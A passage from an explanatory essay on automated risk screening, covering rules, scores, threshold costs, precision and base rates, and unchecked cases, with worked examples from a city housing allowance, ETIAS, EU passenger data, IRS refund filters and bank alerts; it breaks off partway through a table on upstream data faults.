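# Automated risk screening: rules, human override and the quality of the data behind a flag

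## How a screening system turns data into a risk flag

Automated risk screening uses software to check large numbers of people, payments or events quickly and pick out the few that get closer examination. Banks screen transfers for signs of money laundering, tax offices screen returns, and hospitals screen charts for signs that a patient is getting worse. The software works on existing records. When a record meets a stated condition, or a number computed from it is high enough, the system raises a flag, which some sectors call an alert, a hit or a match. In many systems, a staff member then reviews the case and accepts or rejects the flag. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation, in either direction, is an override.

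Flags exist because investigating every file would take too long. A computer can screen a million files overnight, while a trained person may need a day to investigate one. A flag's usefulness depends on the steps that produced it, which are easiest to see by following a single record from start to finish.

### From a payroll line to a case file

Suppose a city pays a housing allowance to tenants on low wages and wants to find those whose wages have risen above the limit without the city knowing. The process starts when a bakery's bookkeeper files a monthly payroll return that lists M. Jansen, born 4 May 1988, with wages of €2,900 for March. That entry is the source record, which the bookkeeper files so that the tax authority can collect the right amount of tax. For the city, it is upstream data, a record that someone else made, often for another purpose, and that the screening system takes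 as input.

The next step is matching, in which the city works out which of its tenants, if any, the payroll line describes. If both files contain a national identity number, the software matches on that. Otherwise, it compares names and birth dates and accepts a pair that is close enough. A wrong match attributes one person's wages to another, and the later steps look the same as they would after a correct match.

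The software then applies a rule, which is a stated condition on recorded data. This rule flags any tenant whose payroll wage is more than 20% above the wage on the claim. Jansen declared €2,200, and his payroll wage of €2,900 is 32% higher, so the system flags him. A city could instead compute a risk score, a number that ranks cases by how likely they are to be the kind it is looking for. It would then need to set a threshold and flag every case that scores at or above it.

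A caseworker opens the file and sees the two wage figures. If she calls Jansen, she learns that his March wages included €750 of back pay after a dispute over shifts, and that he is back to €2,150 in April. Neither database holds this information, and she rejects the flag once she has it. Without the call, she might demand repayment or stop the allowance. A designer can even have the system stop the payment as soon as the flag appears, with a caseworker reviewing the file only if the tenant complains.

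Last, the caseworker records the outcome as "closed, no change". This entry is part of the city's main evidence on whether its rule works, and if the city later builds a statistical model, the model's weights will come from entries like this one. If the caseworker had never phoned, and Jansen had paid to avoid an argument, she would have entered "overpayment recovered", and the mistake would have been counted as a success in the statistics.

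Every case that passes through the chain ends in one of four places, depending on what the system did and what was true.

| | Tenant really overpaid | Tenant not overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| **System flags the claim** | True flag | False flag (false positive) |
| **System clears the claim** | False clearance, or miss (false negative) | True clearance |

Jansen's flag was false, which the city learned by investigating the claim. The city clears claims in the bottom row without investigating them, so it can find the overpayments the system missed only by also investigating a random sample of those claims. The ratio of true to false flags in the top row depends heavily on how rare overpayment is and needs separate treatment.

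### Three ways to produce a flag

The wage rule is a yes/no rule, the simplest kind. Designers can join such rules with "and" and "or", for example so that a wage gap counts only if it lasts two months. That version would not have flagged Jansen. But a single yes/no rule cannot rank cases. A tenant 21% over the declared wage gets the same flag as one 300% over, and a tenant 19% over gets none, no matter how odd the rest of the claim looks.

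A points score avoids this problem by giving each condition a weight and adding up the weights of the conditions that hold. Suppose the city's staff agree on 4 points for the wage gap, 3 for an undeclared second adult registered at the address, 2 for a year without contact with the office, and 1 for a change of bank account in the past three months. The table below lists eight invented tenants, and its last column contains information the city does not have when it decides whom to flag.

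| Tenant | Conditions that hold | Points | What a full inquiry would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wage gap, second adult, no contact | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | Overpaid |
| B | Wage gap, no contact, new account | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | Not overpaid |
| C | Second adult, no contact, new account | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | Overpaid |
| D | Wage gap, new account | 4 + 1 = 5 | Not overpaid |
| E | Wage gap | 4 | Overpaid |
| F | Second adult | 3 | Not overpaid |
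| G | No contact | 2 | Not overpaid |
| H | None | 0 | Not overpaid |

Moving the threshold changes who gets a flag, and with it the count in each of the four boxes.

| Threshold | Tenants flagged | True flags | False flags | Misses | True clearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | A, B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | A, B, C, D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D, E | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
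| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

At a threshold of 9, the city flags no innocent tenants but misses two of the three overpayments. At 4, it finds all three but also flags two innocent tenants. Lower thresholds only add false flags. No threshold flags C without also flagging B, because B has more points. The threshold determines how far down the list the city goes, but the order depends on the weights and the data, so only a change in those could put C above B. A ninth tenant with a second job paid in cash would score 0 and go unflagged at every threshold in the table, because the job has left no record for a rule to use.

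With a learned score, nobody sits round a table to agree on the weights. An analyst takes some thousands of past claims whose outcomes the city has recorded and has a program find the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. One common method, logistic regression, turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −4 + 1.6 × (wage gap) + 1.2 × (second adult) + 0.8 × (no contact) + 0.4 × (new account)

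Each item in brackets equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The weights are invented and proportional to the points above, so the order of the tenants doesn't change, but each tenant now has an estimated probability of being overpaid. The estimates are about 40% for A, 23% for B, 17% for C, 12% for D and 8% for E, falling to 2% for H. (These eight tenants were hand-picked and include more overpayments than the estimates would predict.) More complex methods, such as averaging hundreds of decision trees, may rank tenants better, but they don't produce a sum that people can read.

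Someone still has to turn the probability into a flag by setting a fixed rule, such as "flag at 10% or above". Like any yes/no rule, it treats tenants just above and just below the cut-off differently, even though their scores are nearly the same. The learned score also reflects whatever the outcome column contains. If caseworkers in earlier years investigated mostly tenants with wage gaps, then most of the tenants recorded there as overpaid will have wage gaps.

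### Where the threshold should go

The 10% can come from a short calculation. Write p for the probability that a case is of the kind sought, C_fp for the cost of a false flag and C_fn for the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the city flags the case, it loses something only when the case is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it clears the case, the expected cost is p × C_fn. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

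(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

Adding p × C_fp to both sides gives C_fp < p × (C_fp + C_fn), and dividing by the bracket gives

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false flag, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. At that probability, flagging a case and clearing it do the same expected harm. Out of ten cases that each have a 10% chance of being bad, about one is bad. Flagging all ten produces about nine false flags, and clearing all ten produces about one miss, which does as much harm as nine false flags.

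Among the eight tenants, the rule flags A to D and clears E, whose estimated chance of being overpaid is 8%. E was in fact overpaid, so the city missed a case. Clearing the claim was still right by the calculation, because only about one in twelve tenants who look like E is overpaid, and eleven false flags cost more than one miss. The rule keeps the average cost down over many decisions but doesn't guarantee the right result for any particular tenant.

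The formula can also be used in reverse to find the ratio of costs that a cut-off implies. Using a cut-off of t amounts to treating a miss as (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false flag. Flagging only at 50% or more treats the two as equally bad, while flagging at 2% treats a miss as 49 times as bad. Any cut-off implies such a ratio, even if the office has never discussed it. Often the cut-off depends on staffing. If the city has time for two reviews a week, it takes A and B from the top of the list, and nobody chooses the ratio this implies.

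The cut-off also has to account for the review itself, which costs something even when the flag is true. If every review costs r, the cut-off rises to (C_fp + r) / (C_fp + C_fn), so a review at half the cost of a false flag would move a 10% cut-off to 15%. The cost of a false flag also depends on what happens afterwards. A phone call to Jansen is a small nuisance, but a stopped allowance could mean unpaid rent, so the same score can justify a low cut-off for the call and a much higher one for the stoppage. The cost of a miss usually falls on the city's budget and the cost of a false flag on the tenant, yet the city sets both numbers. Finally, p has to be a real probability, and a score of seven points can't be converted into one until someone has checked what share of past claims with seven points turned out to be overpaid.

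### ETIAS, a screening chain set out in law

European Union law sets out a chain like the city's in unusual detail. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) covers travellers who need no visa for a short visit. Border authorities have had no information about these travellers before they arrive. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) requires these travellers to apply online before they travel, so that the authorities can judge whether they pose a security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risk.

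As of December 2026, ETIAS is not operating and travellers cannot yet apply. In October the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told member states in a letter that it would start in 2027, as Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju* reports. At the end of November there was still no exact date, according to TSN's *За в'їзд до Європи доведеться платити*, a summary of Euronews' *The new European travel rules and tourist taxes coming in 2027* (2026). Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* lists earlier targets of November 2023, 2024, 2025 and the last quarter of 2026, and adds that Poland, by one newspaper's account, now expects April to June 2027. A Croatian border official in Mondo's *ETIAS mijenja putovanja u EU* thought autumn or the end of the year more realistic, because of problems with collecting the €20 fee. Nobody has data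 on how ETIAS performs, so everything below describes its design.

A Canadian teacher who wants to spend a week in Lisbon, for example, fills in a form with her name, date and place of birth, parents' first names, passport details, home address, email, level of education, and a job group chosen from a list. She also answers questions about convictions for listed offences, stays in conflict zones, and orders to leave a country. The system records her IP address. Once it has confirmed that every field is filled in and that it has received the fee, it opens an application file and starts four kinds of check.

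The system mostly applies yes/no rules to database records, and the regulation lists thirteen such rules. For instance, it checks whether the passport is listed as lost or stolen in the Schengen Information System (SIS), a shared store of police and border alerts, or in Interpol's database of stolen documents. It also checks for an SIS alert refusing the traveller entry and for an earlier refusal in ETIAS. To find past overstays, it consults the Entry/Exit System (EES), which records visitors' border crossings and whose roll-out ended only in April 2026. ETIAS gets some of its data from the EES, and problems there have delayed it. *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that technical difficulties and long queues at the EES added to the doubt over the timetable.

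The system also checks her answers to the background questions, where a single "yes" produces a hit. Then it compares her details with a watchlist. Europol, the EU's police agency, and the member states use it to list people they suspect of a terrorist or other serious offence, or have reasonable grounds to believe will commit one.

Finally, it runs what the European Parliament and Council call the screening rules, an algorithm that compares the application with "specific risk indicators". An indicator is a combination of items such as age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, education and job group. This step can flag a traveller with no adverse record anywhere, because she resembles a group. The rules give a yes/no result, and Article 33 contains no points or score. Statistics are used earlier, when the Commission defines the risks from such things as "abnormal rates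 of overstaying" in a group of travellers. The Central Unit, a team inside the EU border agency Frontex, then turns those risks into indicators.

There is no visible threshold either, but someone must still decide how abnormal a rate has to be and how broadly to define an indicator. An indicator that names an age range and a country will produce far more hits than one that adds a city and a job group. For the watchlist, the regulation requires Europol or a member state to assess, before entering data, how the entry would affect the proportion of applications that need manual processing.

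### After the checks

If none of the checks produces a hit, the system issues the authorisation without human involvement. The legislators expected this for "the vast majority" of applications, most of them within minutes. A hit goes first to the Central Unit, which has twelve hours to verify that the data in the application match the data that triggered the hit. If they do not match and there is no other hit, the unit deletes the hit and the system issues the authorisation.

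In this first human check, the Central Unit verifies only whether the match is correct. If the teacher shares a name and birth date with a man whom Spain has barred, the unit can see that he is someone else and that the match is what the regulation calls a "false hit". If she is a harmless tourist who fits a risk indicator exactly, the match is correct and the hit stands, although it is a false flag in the table of four outcomes. Only the next stage can correct this error.

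A National Unit then processes the application manually. This is normally the unit of the member state whose data triggered the hit, or otherwise that of the country the applicant means to visit first. An application with a "yes" to a background question but no other hit also goes to a National Unit for manual processing. The officials must generally decide within 96 hours of the application, with extensions if they ask for more documents. In rare cases they may invite the applicant to an interview, which the legislators expected to happen to fewer than one in a thousand. The officials' freedom to override a hit depends on what produced it.

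| Source of the hit | What the National Unit may do |
|---|---|
| Passport reported lost, stolen or invalid in SIS, or an SIS alert refusing entry | Must refuse |
| Any other database match, including Interpol's stolen documents, a past overstay or an earlier refusal | Assess the risk, then issue or refuse |
| A "yes" to a background question | Assess the risk, then issue or refuse |
| The watchlist | Assess the security risk, then issue or refuse |
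| A risk indicator | Assess the person individually; may never decide automatically on the hit |

The system's recitals rule out any refusal based only on automated processing, so the top row is easy to overlook. If the teacher once reported her passport stolen, then found it, and the report is still in SIS, a human official handles her application but has no power to approve it. If the same report were in Interpol's database instead, the official could use judgement. How much a human signature on such a refusal counts in law is a separate question.

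Other bodies' opinions can also constrain the official. If another member state supplied data that led to the hit, its National Unit has 60 hours to give an opinion, and no reply counts as a positive one. A negative opinion obliges the responsible unit to refuse the authorisation. A negative opinion from Europol is not binding, but an official who issues the authorisation anyway must record the justification on file. Unlike in many screening systems, officials who doubt whether there are sufficient grounds to refuse can issue the authorisation with a flag, visible only to border authorities, that recommends a second check on arrival.

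The staff member who assesses the risk records the result and the reasons. The applicant can appeal against a refusal in the country that issued it. A refusal produces a hit the next time she applies, but it must not automatically lead to another refusal. The system also compares new alerts and watchlist entries with authorisations that are still valid, and a National Unit can revoke an authorisation.

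The Commission is then to use recorded outcomes to define risks, drawing partly on EES figures on overstaying and partly on ETIAS's own figures on refusals. An overstay is something a traveller did, whereas a refusal is an official's decision, quite possibly made after a hit. A group that officials often refuse can therefore acquire its own risk indicator, which will send more of its members to officials. The regulation allows this, but nobody can know before the launch whether it will happen.

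### What written rules offer, and what they lack

A rule's great advantage is that people can read it. Once Jansen is told that his payroll wage was more than 20% above his declared wage, he knows which fact to dispute and which payslip to send. The city can also test the rule before using it by counting how many of last year's claims it flags, and can repeat the count a year later. Similarly, the ETIAS Central Unit must assess each risk indicator before using it and evaluate it afterwards.

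Because the published rules list the permitted ingredients, critics could also object to them before the system had processed any travellers. The European Parliament and Council forbid indicators based solely on sex or age, or based on information that reveals race, ethnic origin or religion, among other things, but they permit the use of nationality and city of residence. According to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, the fundamental rights board that advises Frontex on the rules gives those same two items as examples of prohibited indicators, because they can stand in for race. The objection seems strong. In the board's example of a traveller from Detroit, where it puts the Black share of the population at 80%, an indicator that names the city would come close to singling out travellers by race.

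Rules are bad at accounting for context. The wage rule compares two numbers, and neither shows that Jansen received back pay. Adding a condition for back pay would help the next person in Jansen's position, but not a tenant whose employer typed a wrong digit. Added conditions will never cover every circumstance, which is the main argument for having a person at the end of the process.

Fixed rules also don't adjust when conditions change. A 20% gap is a fair sign of an unreported change when wages are flat, but a poor one in a year when every bakery in the city raises wages. People who mean to cheat can learn the threshold and stay at 19%. For ETIAS, the regulation addresses this by requiring a review of the specific risks at least every six months. That is frequent for legislation, but a smuggling network can change its methods faster.

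A learned score can adapt faster than a rule, because an analyst can refit it whenever new outcomes come in, but it is harder to contest. The EU may face this trade-off at its borders. Statewatch reports that eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases, has announced that ETIAS may use AI, though it is unclear how. Statewatch reads a 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on airline passenger data as barring the use of AI to identify risk criteria, because travellers who cannot find out why a system flagged them may be unable to challenge the result. It also says the EU's AI Act exempts EU information systems in operation before 2 August 2027 from its oversight rules until at least the end of 2030. If that is right, ETIAS would be exempt if it launched in the spring, as Poland expects, but not if it launched in the autumn.

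## How often a flag is right

People who can't contest a flag have less to fear if flags are nearly always right. Counting can show how often they are right, but people use "reliable" to mean at least three different things, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

### Right person, true fact, wrong meaning

EU countries screen airline passengers by comparing their booking records with police databases and with rules drawn from past investigations. In its review of the scheme, the European Commission (2020) describes one rule that flags passengers who buy last-minute tickets in cash for a route that drug traffickers often use. Suppose this rule flags Ana Costa, who is flying from Bogotá to Madrid.

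The system may have flagged the wrong person because it matched A. Costa's booking to another A. Costa's payment. It may have the right person but a false fact, because the travel agent typed "cash" when she paid by card. Or the person and the fact may both be right, but the fact doesn't mean what the rule takes it to mean. This kind of mistake doesn't appear as an error in any database. For example, she may have paid cash for the first available seat because her father died on Tuesday and her brother gave her the money.

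Each of these questions assumes a good answer to the one before it, so the chances multiply:

P(flag right) = P(right person) × P(fact true, if right person) × P(meaning holds, if both)

With invented values of 95%, 98% and 30%, the product is about 28%, ignoring flags that are matched to the wrong person but happen to be right. A supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accurate matching for a system whose flags are wrong about 72% of the time.

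A flag can be wrong because of a bad match, a data error or a bad inference, and each needs a different repair. A shared identity number fixes bad matches, and the travel agent can correct a typing error. Bad inferences remain until someone rewrites the rule or asks the person. Voter-roll checks that pair names and birth dates mainly risk bad matches, while a benefit office that takes a missing return flight to mean emigration risks all three errors. The first human check in ETIAS covers only the match.

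### Why rare targets produce mostly false flags

Precision is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be of the kind sought. It depends on three numbers. Sensitivity (s) is the share of cases of the kind sought that the system flags, the false-positive rate (f) is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and the base rate (b) is the share of the whole population that is of the kind sought. True flags make up s × b of the population and false flags make up f × (1 − b), so

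precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

A sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% would be good performance for most screening systems. If a system with those rates screens 100,000 people and 1% of them are the kind it is meant to find, it flags 900 of those 1,000. It also flags 2% of the other 99,000, or 1,980 people. Of the 2,880 flags, 31% are right. The next table changes only the base rate.

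| Base rate | People of the kind sought | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

The number of false flags is almost the same in all four rows, because nearly everyone is harmless in each. The number of true flags falls from row to row, and so does precision. A supplier who tests a product on a file in which half the cases are fraudulent will therefore report a much higher precision than any customer will get.

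A flag with a precision of 4% still carries information. Dividing true flags by false flags gives the odds that a flag is right:

odds after the flag = b / (1 − b) × s / f

Here s / f is 0.90 / 0.02, or 45, so a flag multiplies the odds by 45 whatever the base rate. In the third row, a flag raises a person's chance from one in a thousand to about one in 23. That is a good reason to look at the file, but not to stop the person's money.

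Under this formula, reducing false positives can improve precision much more than raising sensitivity. In the 1% row, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 31% to 34%, whereas halving the false-positive rate lifts it to 48%. At a base rate of 0.1%, for half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, or 90 false flags among 99,900 harmless people. Few systems that assess people from administrative records are likely to come close to that rate.

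### Airline passengers

EU countries screen booking data that airlines collect for their own business. *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* (Kuşkonmaz, 2026) traces the use of these data in policing to the United States, which, after the attacks of September 2001, required airlines flying there to hand them over. A 2016 EU directive set up a similar scheme, in which each country has a Passenger Information Unit that receives the data and runs the checks. A staff member must review every match before the unit passes anything on to the police, customs or another authority.

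The European Commission found that in 2019 automated processing flagged 0.59% of all passengers whose data the units had collected, and that the units passed on 0.11%. Reviewers therefore dropped 81% of the matches, or 480 of the 590 flagged per 100,000 passengers. The 2018 figures were 0.25% and 0.04%, which means reviewers dropped 84%, though because of rounding the true share could be a couple of points higher or lower.

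The common criticism that passenger screening is wrong more than 80% of the time appears to be based on these figures. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, makes this criticism and cites the court's summary that the analysis falsely identifies five people out of six.

The charge fairly describes the software's output, but 81% is the share of matches that reviewers dropped, which is not quite the same as the share that were wrong. Reviewers thought the remaining 110 passengers were worth another official's time. Some of them were wanted criminals, as the Commission's case studies show, and others were presumably people like Ana Costa. Units in some countries seldom learn which, because the police and other authorities give them little feedback, citing confidentiality, data protection and the length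 of investigations. So the precision of the whole process, including review, is unknown. It could be well below 19% if most of the 110 were harmless, and reviewers may also have dropped some real offenders.

The published rates also combine two kinds of match. A hit on a list of wanted people can be wrong because two people have the same name, which is the Commission's example of a false match. A hit on a booking pattern is wrong when the booking fits the pattern but the suspicion is unfounded. Readers can't tell from a single rate which kind takes up most of the reviewers' time, and some countries had barely begun to use patterns at the time of the review.

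### Tax refunds

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds back a refund when its filters flag the return as possibly filed with a stolen identity. In the 2026 filing season, these filters held 2.6 million returns, and filters for other kinds of refund fraud held another 896,000, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an office within the IRS that helps taxpayers with problems.

The best recent source on the share of flags that are wrong is the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention* (2026), an audit based on the IRS's own records. In 2024, the identity-theft filters selected 4.4 million returns. Of these, 2.4 million were legitimate, and by late December the IRS had confirmed 185,000 as theft. That leaves about 1.8 million returns that were neither legitimate nor confirmed as theft.

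Precision depends on how those 1.8 million returns are counted. If only confirmed thefts count as true flags, precision was about 4%. If every return that nobody has shown to be legitimate counts as theft, it was about 48%. The auditors' headline figure uses the second method, under which 52% of selections in processing year 2024 were legitimate, down from 55% the year before and an average of 59% from 2018 to 2022. True precision must lie between 4% and 48%. It is probably nearer 48%, because thieves have good reason not to answer a letter from the tax office, although some legitimate filers also fail to answer because they never received the letter.

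The same audit also reports that the 2.4 million legitimate returns flagged were only 1.4% of the 163.5 million returns filed that year. That is close to the false-positive rate as defined above, since nearly all returns are legitimate. Both numbers are correct, so an official who wants to reassure people will quote the 1.4%, while a critic will quote the 52%. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2019) used "false positive rate" to mean the share of flags that were wrong, and reported rates of 63% for the identity-theft filters in the first nine months of 2018 and 81% for the other fraud filters. A reader who took 63% to be the share of honest taxpayers flagged would overestimate that share by a factor of about forty.

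Widening a filter can make its flags less accurate. The IRS had been excluding returns with a certain characteristic (redacted in the public version of the audit) from some of its filters, but it dropped the exclusion when fraud of that type increased. Selections of such returns rose from 78,000 in 2023 to 263,000 in 2024, and the share that were legitimate rose from 22% to 50%, or from about 17,000 returns to about 131,000. Roughly 62% of the 185,000 extra selections were therefore legitimate. The comparison is rough, because the amount of fraud changed between the two years and the IRS was still reviewing cases. Still, anyone deciding whether to widen a filter should look at the precision of the added flags, which is usually lower than the average over all flags.

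### Bank alerts

A paper published by the bank-messaging network Swift explains that international standards require banks to monitor their clients' transactions and report suspicious activity. Monitoring software produces a list of alerts. According to PwC (2019), an analyst reviews each alert and either reports it to the authorities or discounts it, in which case nobody investigates further.

Compliance staff commonly say that analysts clear the vast majority of alerts as false positives. That may well be true, and it is what we would expect when targets are rare. But it is an impression from people in the trade, so it isn't comparable with the tax and passenger figures. A usable figure would have to state the number of alerts, the banks and period covered, and, most importantly, what the bank counted as a true alert.

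The choice of which outcome makes an alert count as correct can change the measured precision a hundredfold. In an invented example, a bank's software raises 10,000 alerts, its analysts file 500 reports, the police open 25 investigations, and courts convict five people. The bank could give its precision as 5%, 0.25% or 0.05%. The share of alerts that become reports is the easiest to calculate because the bank has both numbers in its own files, but a report shows only that someone at the bank was suspicious. A bank that fears a fine for failing to report can tell its analysts to report whenever they are in doubt, which raises its measured precision even if no more launderers are caught. Convictions understate the value of the alerts, since a report can help an inquiry that never reaches court.

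In its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, says supervisors should judge banks by whether they give "highly useful information" to government agencies, as well as by legal compliance and reasonable controls. This is a better measure than a count of reports, but a bank can apply it only if the agencies say which reports they used. The Passenger Information Units need the same feedback from the police.

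### The cases nobody checks

All of these figures leave out the cases that nobody looked at, which in any screening system are the majority.

Some flagged cases are never resolved because the taxpayer doesn't reply. When the IRS cannot clear a return from its own data, it sends the taxpayer a letter asking for proof of identity. It sent two such letters until late 2020 and has generally sent one since. If the taxpayer doesn't answer, the agency presumes that a thief filed the return, keeps the refund and eventually archives the file. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund* (2024) tested that presumption by looking for archived returns that seemed legitimate. Among other criteria, the taxpayer had wages on record, the tax withheld was within $100 of the employer's figure, and the following year's return had passed without trouble.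 The researchers found over 88,000 such taxpayers, wrote twice to nearly 4,000 of them offering help, and compared them with the rest.

Just over 7% of those who got the letters went on to prove their identity, against 3.1% of those who didn't. So the reminders led some legitimate taxpayers who had been presumed thieves to come forward, about three years after filing. The experiment doesn't show how many of the other 93% were legitimate. Some will have moved house, and a recorded message warning callers of a wait of up to four weeks may have put others off. The 7% doesn't apply to all 1.6 million archived returns for that tax year, because the researchers had picked the cases most likely to be legitimate. But they also counted 49,510 returns from that year that the IRS had archived because it got no answer and that later proved legitimate, after an average of 18 months. Failure to respond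 is therefore weak evidence of theft, and a precision figure that counts every unanswered case as theft is too high.

In a reply published by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS said that taxpayers can verify their identity by phone, online or in person, and that unanswered cases go into its identity theft process. This may be a sensible way to keep money from thieves, but it's a poor way to measure how well the filters work, because the filter's prediction becomes the recorded outcome when a taxpayer doesn't respond.

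A screening system can also miss cases it should have flagged. A report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office, gives IRS estimates for 2014 (carried in Tax Notes' *IRS Should Update ID Theft Risk Assessment, GAO Says*, 2016). The IRS estimated that it had stopped or recovered $22.5 billion in identity-theft refunds and paid out $3.1 billion. Dividing the first figure by the total gives a sensitivity of 88% by value. But the GAO warned that nobody can know the amount of undetected fraud with confidence, so the 88% is only as reliable as the $3.1 billion estimate. The IRS can also pay a fraudulent refund after correctly flagging the return. For the 2015 season, GAO's *Identity Theft and Tax Fraud* (2016) cites an IRS estimate that, of 1.6 million returns selected for an identity check, about 7,200 were fraudulent but passed it.

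Unchecked cases can also distort an agency's rules when it uses old results to tune them. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 benefit claims, and 2% of claims are overpaid in both. An old rule flags more claims in the north, so inspectors check 1,000 there and find 20 overpayments, but check only 100 in the south and find two. An analyst who treats every unchecked claim as correct will record an overpayment rate of 0.2% in the north and 0.02% in the south. A model built on those rates will rate northern claims ten times as risky. The agency will then send even more inspectors north, where they will find more overpayments, and each year's figures will seem to confirm the rule. The IRS faces a risk of this kind because it builds its filters from the characteristics of "known and potential identity theft", as the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration puts it. A new type of theft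 isn't known until somebody catches it, and an honest return may be counted as a potential theft because the filer never replied to the IRS.

Random checks avoid this circularity because the rule doesn't determine which claims are inspected. If the inspectors also drew 500 claims at random from each district, they would find about ten overpayments in each, and the apparent difference between the districts would disappear.

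Random checks of cleared cases also allow an estimate of sensitivity. In the example of 100,000 people with a base rate of 1%, the system correctly flagged 900 people and cleared 97,120, including 100 it should have flagged. The office doesn't know about those 100. If it investigates 5,000 cleared cases at random and finds five misses, it can estimate the total at 5 / 5,000 × 97,120, or about 97 misses. The estimated sensitivity is then 900 / (900 + 97), or 90%. But five is a small number, and luck could have made it two or ten. The usual 95% range runs from about 32 misses to 227, so the office could say only that sensitivity is somewhere between 80% and 97%.

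That is a lot of work for a rough answer. The office would have investigated 5,000 people it didn't suspect, more than the 2,880 it had flagged. Sampling unevenly would take less work. The office might check one in five of the cases that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and one in a hundred of the rest. Each miss in the first group then counts as five, and each miss in the second as a hundred. As long as every cleared case had some known chance of selection, the weighted total is a fair estimate. Very rare harms remain difficult to measure. If one traveller in a million is a terrorist, no sample of cleared passengers of a practical size is likely to contain one, so a government that claims its screening catches most terrorists can't demonstrate it this way.

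### Whether a low figure condemns a system

EDRi argues that an error rate above 80% is enough on its own to show that automated passenger analysis cannot achieve its purpose and is therefore unnecessary. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the scheme in 2022, accepting individual review as the way to catch the mistakes.

The simple version of EDRi's argument would rule out even checks that few people would object to, such as one that takes a clerk ten minutes, that the person never hears about, and that prevents a kidnapping one time in 23. By the calculation in the previous section, flags with a precision of 4% are worth acting on whenever a miss does more than about 22 times the harm of a false flag. For grave crimes and brief desk checks, the ratio could be in the thousands.

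But this defence has two conditions, and the passenger scheme only partly meets them. The check must place little burden on the person flagged, which is plausible for the 480 whom reviewers drop at their desks but much less so for the 110 whose names go to the police. Even a desk check intrudes somewhat, since an official opens a traveller's record, and the European Commission itself says that false positives intrude on people's rights more than merely storing their data does. The flags must also prevent the grave harm often enough. The Commission's case studies include the arrest of a kidnapping suspect as he landed and the discovery that a convicted sex offender was waiting for three children travelling alone. These cases show that the scheme sometimes catches the people it is meant to catch, but not how often, and nobody can measure the benefit without the missing feedback from the police.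 On this evidence, I think EDRi is wrong to treat 80% as decisive, but governments haven't supplied the figures that would refute it.

The IRS makes a similar defence and supports it with better figures. Its Taxpayer Services Division concedes that proving one's identity is a burden, but says it is a lighter one than having a thief's return posted to one's account. At the time of the audit, that took about 18 months to sort out. Many of the checks are little trouble for the taxpayer. In 2024 and most of 2025, the agency resolved 955,000 selections from its own data without writing to anyone. When taxpayers did have to verify their identity in processing years 2023 and 2024, the agency posted their returns within 13 days of verification, on average.

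According to the audit, the IRS protected $4.2 billion in 2024 by confirming 185,000 thefts, but it also selected 2.4 million legitimate returns. That is 13 legitimate taxpayers for each confirmed theft, and $1,750 protected for each legitimate taxpayer selected. By this rough test, the filters do more good than harm if the average false flag does less than $1,750 of harm. A delay of a few weeks surely does most people less harm than that.

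### Who pays for a false flag

An average doesn't show how unevenly the harm from false flags is spread. A bank pays its analysts to clear false alerts, but a customer whose payment it holds up in the meantime may pay the rent late. A traveller whose name goes to the police by mistake loses time at the airport and may miss a connecting flight. The Treasury keeps the money that tax filters save, while legitimate taxpayers wait for their refunds.

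Some of them wait a long time because the check is hard to complete. People whose returns the IRS has stopped for suspected identity theft can call a dedicated phone line. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reports that this line received 2.4 million calls in the 2026 season and that only 19% reached an employee. Many of those calls will have been repeat attempts, so the share of people who eventually got through was probably higher. IRS management says most taxpayers verify themselves online, but that option doesn't help much if someone lacks a reliable connection.

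Taxpayers who never complete the check lose the whole refund unless they come forward later. The Taxpayer Advocate Service identified 88,000 who were probably honest. Their median income was less than $7,500 and their median unpaid refund was about $1,800, nearly a quarter of a year's income for someone at both medians. The IRS could have sent each of them a second letter for the price of postage.

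## How errors in upstream data become wrong flags

A reminder letter helps one taxpayer at a time, but a fault in the records that causes one wrong flag will keep causing them until somebody repairs the data. Screening offices are badly placed to notice such faults because they seldom create the records they use.

### Five ways a record can go wrong

A flag can be wrong because a record is missing or stale, meaning once true but no longer. Software can also join a record to the wrong person, or a calculation can change its value before the rule reads it. An accurate record can still measure something other than what the rule needs, as when Jansen's March wages included back pay. The examples below come from the city's wage check and from a check for claimants who have moved abroad.

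| Fault | How it creates a false flag | How it creates a miss | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing record | A traveller's flight home is not on file | A cash job is not on file | False flags if the rule looks for a gap, misses if it looks for an entry |
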